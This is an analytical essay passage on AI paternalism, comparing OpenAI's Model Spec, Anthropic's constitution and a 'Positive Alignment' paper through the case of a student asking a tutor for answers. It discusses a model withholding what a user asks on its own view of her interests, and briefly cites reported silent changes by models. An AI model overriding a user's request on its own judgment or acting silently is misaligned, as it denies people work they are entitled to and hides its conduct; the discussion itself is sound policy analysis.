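The passage that bears most directly on paternalism appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the new text at length. According to this passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may consider what a user would think on reflection and, for example, point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

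This clearly rejects the argument that the student would want the harder lesson if she understood its value. Under the Spec, the model could mention the exam and ask whether she still wanted the answer, but if she said yes, it would normally have to give her the answer. The quoted passage doesn't settle what happens if she had told the model in September not to do so. Earlier versions of the Spec let a later instruction supersede an earlier one from the same person, which would favour her request in March.

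In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This position is in tension with its plan to improve models using the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, because someone has to decide which learning outcomes count. The position and the plan are compatible if the outcomes are used to improve how well a model teaches, but not to determine whether it does what an adult asks.

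The Spec also helps third-party buyers. According to Newsroom America, developers direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and users direct it within the developers' limits. A company that builds a tutor for schools could presumably tell the model to withhold answers, and pupils couldn't override that instruction.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz's criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case, since the model can warn the user in one sentence and the user can still send the email. A student who has given contradictory instructions six months apart would be a better example.

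Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. Claude is meant to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

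That test works well for the student if she has told Claude about her exam. If she hasn't, Claude has to estimate what she would endorse, and OpenAI's Spec says a model must not treat that kind of prediction as a decision. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, so the two companies may want similar behaviour in most cases. But Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. The silent changes that AlShikh reports are a reason to insist that Claude tell the user whenever it acts on that judgment.

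*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, says more about who may define flourishing, though it isn't any company's policy. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, but others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development.

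On this account, the user has consented to the coach's guidance in September. But *Positive Alignment* lets communities as well as individuals set goals. It proposes many centres of oversight so that no single institution decides for everyone, though a community could still impose its view of the good life on its own members. A religious school might train its tutor to promote a way of life that one of its pupils has begun to doubt. An adult could switch to another assistant, but a fifteen-year-old may have to use the one her school provides.
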